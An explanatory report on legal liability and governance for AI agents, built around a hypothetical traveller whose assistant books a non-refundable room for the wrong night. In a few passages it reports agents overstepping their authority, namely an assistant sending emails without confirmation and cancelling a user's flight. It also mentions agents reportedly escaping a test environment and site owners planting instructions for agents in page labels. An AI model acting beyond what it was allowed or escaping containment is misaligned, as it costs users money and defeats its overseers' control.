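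A contract usually stands despite one side's mistake unless the other side knew of the mistake or should have. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. To decide whether the side that gained had known of the mistake, the judges examined what its programmer had in mind. That test is harder to apply to a language model than to a program that follows fixed rules, because the model's developers never considered the particular order. A model law that a United Nations commission adopted in 2024 includes an optional rule for such cases. Under this rule, the other party can't rely on an automated action if it knew or should have known that the principal could not reasonably have expected that action. The rule might cover an order for forty hotel rooms, but not an order for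 one room at the normal price, because the hotel would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

**Agency law.** The law treats Ana's assistant as a tool she uses, not as her agent, because only a person or an organisation can be a legal agent. The assistant's maker could be her agent if it undertakes to act for her, and would then owe her loyalty and reasonable care. Taking a secret commission from a hotel would breach the duty of loyalty. Makers therefore have a reason to say in their terms that the customer operates the software.

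**Consumer and travel law.** The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from an online purchase excludes hotel rooms booked for fixed dates. Two other rules may help Ana more. An online trader must make sure the consumer expressly acknowledges an obligation to pay, and any order button must make that obligation clear. If the trader breaks either rule, the order doesn't bind the consumer. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), which concerned rooms reserved through Booking.com, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that only the words on the button count. Ana's assistant may have ordered without any button, and it is unsettled whether its message counts as her acknowledgement.

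The platform also sold Ana a train ticket and a room together for one trip with an overnight stay, which probably makes the purchase a package under EU travel law. A traveller can cancel a package before it starts for a reasonable fee, even if the seller calls it non-refundable. The fee has to take account of any costs the seller saves and any money it makes by reselling. If the room resells for €150 and the ticket can't be resold, the fee on the €240 package would be €90, and Ana would get €150 back. She would have to buy another €60 ticket, which leaves her €90 better off.

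**The assistant's maker.** Her most promising claim is for breach of contract, because contract law generally lets a customer recover purely financial losses. A 2019 EU directive requires digital services to be as good as consumers can reasonably expect, whether they pay money or provide personal data. Its remedies are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, which for a €20 subscription would be worth far less than €180. National law governs damages. In Germany, for instance, the supplier has to pay them unless it shows it wasn't at fault.

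It is hard to say whether one misreading makes the service defective. If good assistants misread one message in a hundred, the maker can argue that Ana received the reliability she paid for. She can answer that customers may reasonably expect an assistant to check an ambiguous date before it buys something non-refundable. Her argument seems stronger, because the maker could have built in that check without having a model that never errs.

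### Terms that bind the user

A maker can also try to settle who answers for harm in the terms it sets for users. Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, books, buys and telephones businesses for its users. Its terms allow it to enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user, according to the website of Captain Compliance, a privacy firm. ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, describes the same power and says that testers found the assistant sending emails without explicit confirmation. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that Instinct cancelled one user's flight while handling a query and ran up a $200 fee for a missed restaurant reservation.

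An assistant that books things needs some authority to commit its user, or no hotel would accept its orders, but it doesn't need a clause that frees its maker from paying for the maker's own mistakes. Under EU law, a term may be unfair if it improperly limits a consumer's rights when a supplier performs badly, and an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill and doesn't let them exclude that duty. American courts enforce clauses like the maker's more readily, often together with one that sends disputes to private arbitration. The fourth gap is therefore much wider for an American user than for Ana, although Ana may read the clause, believe it and never complain.

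### Negligence and purely financial loss

To win a negligence claim against the hospital, Ana would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, breached that duty and caused her loss. The duty is the main obstacle, because many legal systems, including those of England, Germany and most US states, restrict claims for financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damaged property. An exception covers people who reasonably rely on a statement from someone who has taken responsibility for its accuracy. A hospital arguably takes that responsibility for the date of an appointment, but it is less clear that the responsibility extends to hotel bookings that patients make around the date. French law has no general rule against recovering purely financial losses. A claim against a public hospital may also have to go through special procedures.

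Courts can't ask what the assistant intended. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer draws on legal scholars who would hold such systems to objective standards of conduct and place responsibility on the people who design, deploy and rely on them. In Ana's case, a court would then ask how a reasonably designed assistant would handle a vague date.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

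The EU has rewritten its rules on defective products to include software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they were not at fault. It covers AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

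The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but they count as new products if they are substantially modified, including through an update or continued learning. Some countries are late in adopting the rules. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

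Ana can't use the directive to recover her €180 because it expressly leaves purely financial loss to other laws. The directive compensates death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used purely for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. An assistant's manufacturer could therefore be liable if the assistant destroyed her only copies of family photographs.

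Suppose instead that the wrong date had made Ana miss an urgent treatment, and her condition worsened. The directive would then help her in several ways:

- She must prove a defect, her damage and the link between them, but if her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.
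- The hospital's vague sentence would not reduce what the maker owes her, although her own negligence could.
- The maker can't exclude this liability in its terms.

The maker could still avoid liability by proving that the best scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. This would be hard to argue about ambiguous dates. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

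If the maker is outside the EU, Ana can claim against its importer or authorised representative. If she can't find a liable company in the EU, a distributor has one month to name one or becomes liable itself. The same can apply to an online marketplace that appears to be the seller. These rules work better for goods in a warehouse than for software that Ana downloads directly from a foreign website. The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If Ana installed such an assistant herself, she might have no manufacturer to claim against.

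### The AI Act, the UK and the United States

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies but doesn't create a right to compensation. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses one in its professional work. The assistant's maker is a provider, a hospital that buys a booking agent is a deployer, and Ana is neither. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts another system to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

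| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Manage risks, build in logging and human oversight | Provider of a listed high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| Follow instructions, assign competent overseers, keep logs for at least six months | Deployer of a listed high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Both | August 2028 |

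A 2026 amendment extended deadlines under the EU AI Act, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly provided extra time. The duty to disclose already affects agents that telephone businesses, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*. The high-risk list includes systems that rank emergency patients but not travel assistants. Once the logging duty takes effect, a product without the required logging will also be presumed defective under the liability directive.

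The UK still relies on its Consumer Protection Act of 1987, which was written for goods and probably doesn't cover software supplied without a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began reviewing the act in 2025. The United States leaves liability mostly to its states. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't careless or that the system didn't cause the loss. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a family pursue a claim that the chatbot Character.AI was a defective product, but the parties settled before a final ruling.

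### When the bank refuses

In the EU, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. Ana allowed her assistant to spend €400 on the visit, so the €180 payment was probably authorised, even though it was for the wrong night. If the assistant had spent €600, the bank would have a weaker case for refusing a refund, especially if a signed mandate showed the limit.

American law on electronic transfers is harsher to customers who share their login details. If a customer gives someone the means of access to an account, that person's transfers aren't "unauthorised" until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Congress wrote this rule for people, so whether it applies to agents is open to argument. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their credentials would bear the losses. According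 to Hong's *'You don't want rogue agents'* (2026), the bank also blocks outside agents that log in this way, though it supports data sharing through authorised services. Blocking protects customers from some losses, but it also prevents those willing to take the risk from using agents this way.

### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the airline's site ruled out the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

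Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

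The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. It would help Ana if the hospital's agent had given her a false date, but it helps less when a message is ambiguous. It doesn't cover mistakes made by a customer's own assistant.

Later American cases have concerned the companies behind the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened candidates. The claim could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The ruling was preliminary, but it shows how a software supplier can become directly answerable when its customers delegate decisions to it. The appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated the shopping agent as a tool. None of these cases establishes who pays when a consumer's assistant buys the wrong thing. Mohanty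 likewise finds no settled framework for dividing liability along a chain of agents.

### Gaps in law and gaps in proof

Better records would close some of the four gaps, while others would remain even if everyone knew exactly what had happened.

| Gap | What is missing | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can identify the party | Proof | Identified agents and preserved logs |
| Nobody was at fault | Law, where a claim depends on fault | Liability without fault for the loss concerned |
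| The party can't pay or is abroad | Money or enforcement | Insurance, a compensation fund or a local representative |
| A contract shifted the loss | Law where courts enforce the term, otherwise awareness | A ban on such terms, and cheap complaints |

Ana's main problem is proof, because contract law already gives her a plausible claim if she can show what the assistant did. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have helped claimants in fault-based cases obtain evidence and prove causation, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The AI Act does not provide compensation, which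 weakens that reply.

One gap in the law is harm that agents do before anyone sells them. The product liability directive exempts a manufacturer that hasn't placed its product on the market or put it into service, and it compensates only natural persons. It therefore wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, a company, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. According to Stanciuc, the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act to cover development and testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes harm during testing as part of the renewed debate.

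### Who should pay?

**The deployer.** The simplest proposal is to make the company that offers an agent pay for its mistakes, much as employers pay for those of their staff. (The AI Act would usually call that company the provider.) Ana knows which company that is, and the company can improve the agent, limit its powers and spread the cost over all its customers. But agents from two companies were involved in her loss, so the rule doesn't by itself settle which company pays. A small firm might also have to pay for a fault in a model it bought and can't inspect.

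**Whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply.** The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in 1970. Suppose one errand in 100 loses €180, an expected loss of €1.80 per errand, and the precautions cost the following:

| Precaution | Cost per errand | Share of losses it prevents | Saving after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the date back to the hospital | €0.05 | 90% | €1.57 |
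| The hospital sends the date in a separate field | €0.10 | 80% | €1.34 |
| Ana spends five minutes checking | €1.00 | 95% | €0.71 |

The maker should act first. Once it does, the remaining expected loss is €0.18, and Ana's check is no longer worth her time. This is a good argument against blaming users for not supervising an agent they bought to save effort. But courts rarely know these costs, and finding them out could easily cost more than €180. The rule therefore works better for legislators setting a general standard than for judges deciding one small claim.

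Under **joint and several liability**, Ana could collect the full €180 from any responsible party, which could then recover shares from the others. If the hospital, the maker and the hotel were each responsible for a third, each would pay €60. If the hotel went bankrupt, the other two might have to pay €90 each, but Ana would still get her €180. The product liability directive already uses this rule where several companies are liable for the same damage. But a wealthy company may have to pay for another party's mistake, and may then refuse to deal with small firms' agents.

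**Compulsory insurance.** Insurance covers harm caused by parties that can't pay for it themselves. Under a British law from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car first compensates the victim of an accident, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Under a similar rule, Ana would be paid quickly, without an argument over the word "forward".

Agents are harder to insure than cars, because copies of one model can all fail on the same sentence. Imagine an insurer that covers 1,000 errands, each with a 1% chance of losing €180. If the failures are independent, reserves of €3,420, enough for 19 claims, would cover the losses more than 99% of the time. If the agents all fail together or not at all, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying €180,000. Insurers also have little experience with such claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced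 optional exclusions for generative AI. A legal duty to insure could stop many small firms from offering agents if nobody will sell them a policy.

The law could give an agent legal personality, allowing it to own assets, carry insurance and be sued in its own name, as a company can. Shavit and colleagues cite proposals that combine personality with mandatory insurance. Legal personality would be most useful for an agent that controls a digital wallet and keeps trading after its owner has disappeared, because its victims would still have a fund to claim against. The European Parliament asked the Commission in 2017 to consider a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots, but concluded in 2020 that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

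The victim's compensation comes from the fund, and lawmakers can require the agent's owner to provide one without making the agent a legal person. Legal personality without enough money to pay claims would leave victims worse off, because a company could put each risky agent into a separate legal entity holding only €10. If Ana won her case against the assistant, she could then collect no more than that.

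## Making rules for a network nobody owns

A compensation fund helps Ana only if somebody makes agent owners pay into it, and no single body can do that across the whole agentic web. The hospital, the travel platform and the maker of her assistant may be in three different countries, and none can give the others orders. Each can still take some precautions alone, though how far those go depends on the governance tier.

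### Who can act at each tier

Reid and colleagues identify who could apply each safeguard they discuss. The table gives examples, some adapted to Ana's errand.

| Tier | Safeguards that become necessary | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Fixed forms for handoffs; a log of what each agent inferred; one agent to propose a payment and another to approve it | The organisation alone |
| Federated | A joint log; shared monitoring data; a procedure for suspending an agent | The participants, or the operator of their marketplace |
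| Open | Registries that link agents to their owners; reputation records; penalties that reach an owner abroad | Standards bodies, infrastructure operators and legislators |

An organisation can use the safeguards in the first row wherever it deploys an agent, though it may need a supplier's help. When a hospital buys a booking agent that a vendor runs, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying it, so the hospital has authority over the system even if only the vendor can switch on the log. The hospital should settle the logging arrangements in the purchase contract.

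Reid and colleagues distinguish two settings in the open tier. An organisation can tightly restrict what its agent does, or it can deploy a general-purpose agent and take part in "polycentric" governance, in which participants voluntarily adopt shared standards and build the infrastructure to support them. The hospital can easily restrict its agent, which could change appointments for patients who present a valid token and refuse all other requests. Ana's assistant can't be restricted this tightly, because she wants it to work with hotels it has never dealt with before. Makers of general-purpose assistants therefore depend far more on public infrastructure than the hospital does.

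Agreements are also much less effective in the open tier. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability don't deter an agent, whose identity may be temporary. A marketplace can suspend a dishonest hotel's agent, but on the open web the same software can return an hour later under another name, so someone has to connect the new name to the old owner to enforce an agreement.

### Four ways to make common rules

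| Model | Who decides | How it enforces a rule | Whom it tends to shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Its owner | Blocks or expels the agent | Rivals' agents, and users who reject its terms |
| Open protocol under a foundation | Maintainers and member companies | Messages in the wrong format fail | People who can't spare an engineer to take part |
| Membership network | The network, through contracts with its members | Refunds, fines and expulsion | Firms that no member will sponsor |
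| Public regulation | Legislators and regulators | Orders, fines and court judgments | Small firms that can't afford to comply |

**Platforms** act fastest. A travel platform could remove a fraudulent hotel within minutes or refuse every order that lacks a full date. But a platform's owner may also compete with the companies it makes rules for. Amazon decides which shopping agents may enter its store and also offers its own shopping assistant. In January 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon's "Buy for Me" service, which uses an agent to buy from other companies' websites, had listed their products without asking them. Amazon answered that the retailers could opt out. It had wanted Perplexity to give it roughly the same option.

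Chaffer proposes that the user's delegation determine whom an agent acts for and that the platform's permission determine where it may act. This would leave the platform with the power to refuse agents access, which Amazon used against Perplexity. Chaffer calls the resulting differences in what agents can do "agentic inequality" and wants open standards for access. A simpler rule would require a platform to apply the same conditions to its own agent and to everyone else's, but somebody outside the platform would have to enforce it.

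Open protocols enforce some rules automatically. Chaffer's example is Bitcoin, whose software rejects a transfer without a valid signature. Software can't reject a room booking for the wrong night in the same way, because the order itself is valid. A protocol also can't expel anyone, and an agent that lies in correctly formatted messages still complies with it.

Foundations are supposed to prevent any one company from controlling a protocol. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol. Under its launch arrangements, a governing board controls the budget and admits projects, while each project's maintainers decide technical questions. The foundation's largest members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so companies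 that sell agents are writing the rules together. Anyone who dislikes the result may copy and change the protocol, but a private version is useless until other people adopt it. Chaffer also sees a risk that if agents can't operate without an entry in a central registry, its operator becomes a gatekeeper much like a platform.

The **membership network**, such as Visa or Mastercard, is the only one of these models with a cheap, established way to return a customer's money. Banks join the network and agree to its rules. To accept cards, a merchant needs a member bank, which has to cover refunds if the merchant goes bankrupt and so has a reason to check merchants before admitting them. An agent network could work similarly, with a sponsor responsible for each assistant.

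The expense depends on how often agents fail. For consumer credit cards, EU law caps the fee that a shop's bank pays the cardholder's bank at 0.3% of the payment, or €0.54 on a €180 room. If the average loss were €1.80 per errand, as in the comparison of precautions, refunds alone would cost more than three times that fee. The network would so have a financial reason to require the cheapest precaution, which is reading the dates back to the hospital.

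Card networks also show that competitors who write rules together can use them to shut out rivals. Banks used to own Visa and Mastercard, and the networks' rules barred member banks in the United States from issuing American Express or Discover cards. In 2003, a US appeals court upheld a ruling that this broke antitrust law.

**Public regulation** is the only model that binds people who never agreed to it, including the owners of platforms and networks. It is also slow. The EU, for example, has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027. Public bodies can have conflicts of interest too. A health authority that writes the rules for patients' assistants may also run a booking app that it wants patients to use instead.

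These models work best in combination. An agreed data format could carry Ana's appointment date, and a payment network could refund her. The law could stop whoever runs either one from excluding a rival without good reason, as it already does for card networks.

### Who had produced what by late 2026

Most of the finished standards that agents use come from earlier work on logins, websites and credentials. The rules written for agents are mainly drafts, voluntary guidance or specifications that companies adopted without waiting for a formal standards body.

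| Body | Finished | Unfinished, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| W3C | Verifiable credentials, Trace Context | A charter for an Agentic Web Working Group |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | OAuth and its extensions, Privacy Pass | Web Bot Auth, preferences for AI use of content, many drafts on agents |
| Linux Foundation, including the Agentic AI Foundation | MCP and A2A, published and in use | Common MCP methods for delegation and discovery |
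| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), US | A general AI risk framework (2023), which is voluntary | Work on agent security and identity |
| Singapore and the Five Eyes governments | Voluntary guidance on agents | – |

Le Hegaret finalised the W3C strategy team's paper on 20 October, for discussion at the organisation's annual meeting in Dublin. KIberblick's *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (2026) summarises the paper's proposals. A new working group would deal with agents' security, privacy and identity, and with how WebMCP fits the web's existing languages. Nine principles would supplement W3C's ethical guidelines. People should give real consent before an action with serious consequences, and be able to see what the agent did, undo it where possible and withdraw the agent's authority. Payments should come with spending limits, clear receipts and a way to complain.

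Ana had a spending limit, but the hotel's terms left her no way to undo the booking. The proposals would help her only if hotels and platforms had to follow them, and W3C can't compel anyone to do so. KIberblick expects the proposals to take years to become standards, if they ever do.

*Reflections from TPAC 2026* (de Vries, 2026), written by a member of W3C's Advisory Board, reports "broad consensus" at the meeting to form the working group. The members had not yet agreed on the rules themselves, and *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group's charter was still a proposal on 17 November.

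Accessibility, Flanagan's subject, shows why it matters who takes part. Browsers produce a simplified description of each page, called the accessibility tree, for the screen readers that blind people use, and agents increasingly read it too. Flanagan thinks this could lead site owners to label their buttons more carefully, which would help everyone, or to fill the labels with instructions to agents, which blind visitors would have to listen to. The W3C paper proposes guidance against such instructions, and the draft charter would require the new group to coordinate with W3C's accessibility groups.

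W3C also publishes documents that look more official than they are. Yasskin and Capadisli (2026), in *User Agents*, write that software acting for a person on the web owes that person protection, honesty and loyalty, and must put the person's interests first in a conflict. But this is a Group Note, which neither W3C nor its members endorse. W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group Charter* (2025) allows the group to write reports but not to put documents on the track to becoming standards. Community groups can publish specifications, but these needn't represent W3C members' views.

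One such group notes that site owners have no machine-readable way to govern what agents do, and it is working on this problem. The hospital can publish a preference about copying its pages, but it has no standard way to state that agents may move an appointment and must ask the patient before cancelling one.

The IETF's two most relevant working groups have narrow scopes. According to *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026), one works on a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, but does not cover enforcing those preferences or checking compliance. The other, Web Bot Auth, works on verifying which crawler or agent is making a request. Flanagan found less duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

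Proposals for agent communication are accumulating at the IETF, where one session request lists at least seven related drafts. In March 2026 the IETF held a meeting to coordinate this work, though the Internet Society says the meeting was not intended to form a working group. In November participants discussed how to trace delegation between agents. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements*, by Reddy, Sarker and Yao (2026) of Nokia and China Mobile, was due to expire on 23 November. A company that advertises "support for an IETF draft" may be supporting a text that only its authors have approved. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) similarly warns that a proposed change to OAuth doesn't become a standard just because the working group discusses it.

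MCP and A2A, both Linux Foundation projects, are further along in practice than most of these drafts because developers already build on them, but they are still incomplete. MCP's *Agents Charter* acknowledges that systems built around agents leave delegation, discovery and longer exchanges to "ad hoc conventions". A 2025 position paper, *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, lists four things that agents from different developers need to work together: messages, shared descriptions of how to interact, a way to track a task, and a way to find each other. Agreement on all four would connect more agents, but it would not get Ana a refund or settle who is responsible for what the agents do.

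The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It had already asked the public for information about securing agents, and it published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority. These were consultations and imposed no duties on companies. Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 that asks organisations to limit risks before deployment, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* the same year. The main advantage of such guidance over an unfinished standard is that organisations can follow it immediately, though they can also ignore it.

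### A bounded economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose designing markets for AI agents to trade in before those markets grow out of control. They call such a market a "sandbox economy" and describe it by whether people designed it or it emerged on its own, and by its permeability, meaning how easily money and disruption pass between it and the human economy. They expect the present course to lead to a highly permeable economy that nobody designed.

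Lower permeability could contain a shared mistake. Suppose 1,000 assistants misread the same message from the hospital and each tries to buy a €180 room for the wrong night. Without a limit, their users lose €180,000. If the market limits assistants' total spending on such rooms to €20,000 an hour, only 111 bookings can go through in the first hour. That gives people time to notice the mistake, but the limit also blocks guests who have the right date.

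Tomašev and colleagues also consider giving every user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency, so that agents compete for scarce things on equal terms. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal resources bidding for goods. For example, if three assistants each hold 100 credits and want the hotel's last room for Tuesday, they bid according to how much their users need it, and the winner gives up as many credits as the second-highest bid.

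| Guest | Bid | Result | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | Gets the room for 30 credits and the usual €180 | 70 |
| Second guest | 30 | Looks elsewhere | 100 |
| Third guest | 10 | Looks elsewhere | 100 |

A richer guest can't simply outbid her, and an assistant that always bids high will soon run out of credits. The proposal also includes "mission economies", which would reward agents for contributing to a public goal such as a scientific result. All this would need credentials that establish who an agent acts for, records of its past conduct, a way to show that each account belongs to a different person, and automated monitors that pass difficult cases to people.

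The boundary between credits and money is the weakest part. If guests can sell credits for euros, wealth still decides who gets the room. If they can't, the hotel gains little by accepting credits and may prefer an ordinary auction. Guests could also pay each other outside the system to withdraw a bid. Agents already shop on ordinary websites with money, so a government or a group of large platforms would have to impose the boundary on an existing market.

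Equal credits wouldn't make the agents equal either. In Anthropic's office market, people with the stronger model got better prices from the same starting budget, and a stronger model would probably bid better too. Credits are also a poor measure of medical need. A patient who spent theirs last week could lose an urgent appointment to someone with a full balance. A mission's sponsors might choose a goal that suits them. The proposal is conceptual, and Tomašev and colleagues didn't test whether language models behave better in such a market. The spending limit is the easiest part to try, because a marketplace could introduce it without a new currency.

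### Which protections need a gatekeeper

Control by one operator doesn't guarantee much safety, though a platform that admits only approved agents may look safer than an open network. OpenClaw's malicious add-ons came from a central catalogue and Moltbook's exposed database had a single operator, so in both cases somebody could have checked, but didn't.

Many of the protections in Ana's errand work without anyone deciding who may join the network.

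| Protection | Does it need a gatekeeper? |
|---|---|
| Spending cap | No, her payment provider enforces it |
| Narrow permissions | No, the hospital checks the token |
| Reading the date back | No, the assistant and the hospital can do it between them |
| Separating instructions from data | No, the assistant's maker builds it in |
| Keeping an expelled agent from returning | Yes, somebody has to recognise its owner |
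| Finding price increases across platforms | Yes, somebody has to be able to demand the data |
| A guaranteed refund | Yes, somebody has to make the responsible party pay |

Proof of authority belongs mostly with the first group. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan explains that a service can confirm that an agent has authority to take an action without necessarily learning who granted it. Flanagan worries that systems for tracing agents could reveal too much, because an instruction can contain more information than a browsing history. For example, a traveller might ask for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

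Openness and safety conflict over expulsion, because expelling a dishonest agent does little if its owner can easily rejoin. Suppose a fraudulent hotel agent takes €180 from each victim, and a new identity costs €5. Even if the network expels the agent after every fraud, its owner makes €175 each time. If the network requires a €500 deposit and keeps it on expulsion, the owner loses money when the agent is expelled after two frauds, which bring in €360, but profits after three, which bring in €540. The deposit therefore works only if somebody catches the agent by its second victim. It also keeps out honest people who build their own assistants and can't spare €500. Checking owners' legal identities would be cheaper for these people, but they would have to give up more privacy.

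The web already restricts who can certify websites and leaves its other functions open. Anyone can start a website without permission, but browsers warn visitors away unless a certificate authority has confirmed who controls its domain. Many such authorities exist, and some issue certificates for free. In 2011 attackers used one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, to create false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

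Several competing registries could vouch for agents' owners in the same way, so no single registry could exclude Ana's assistant. Someone would still have to decide which registries to trust. For websites, browser makers do that, and some of them, including Google and Microsoft, now also sell agents.
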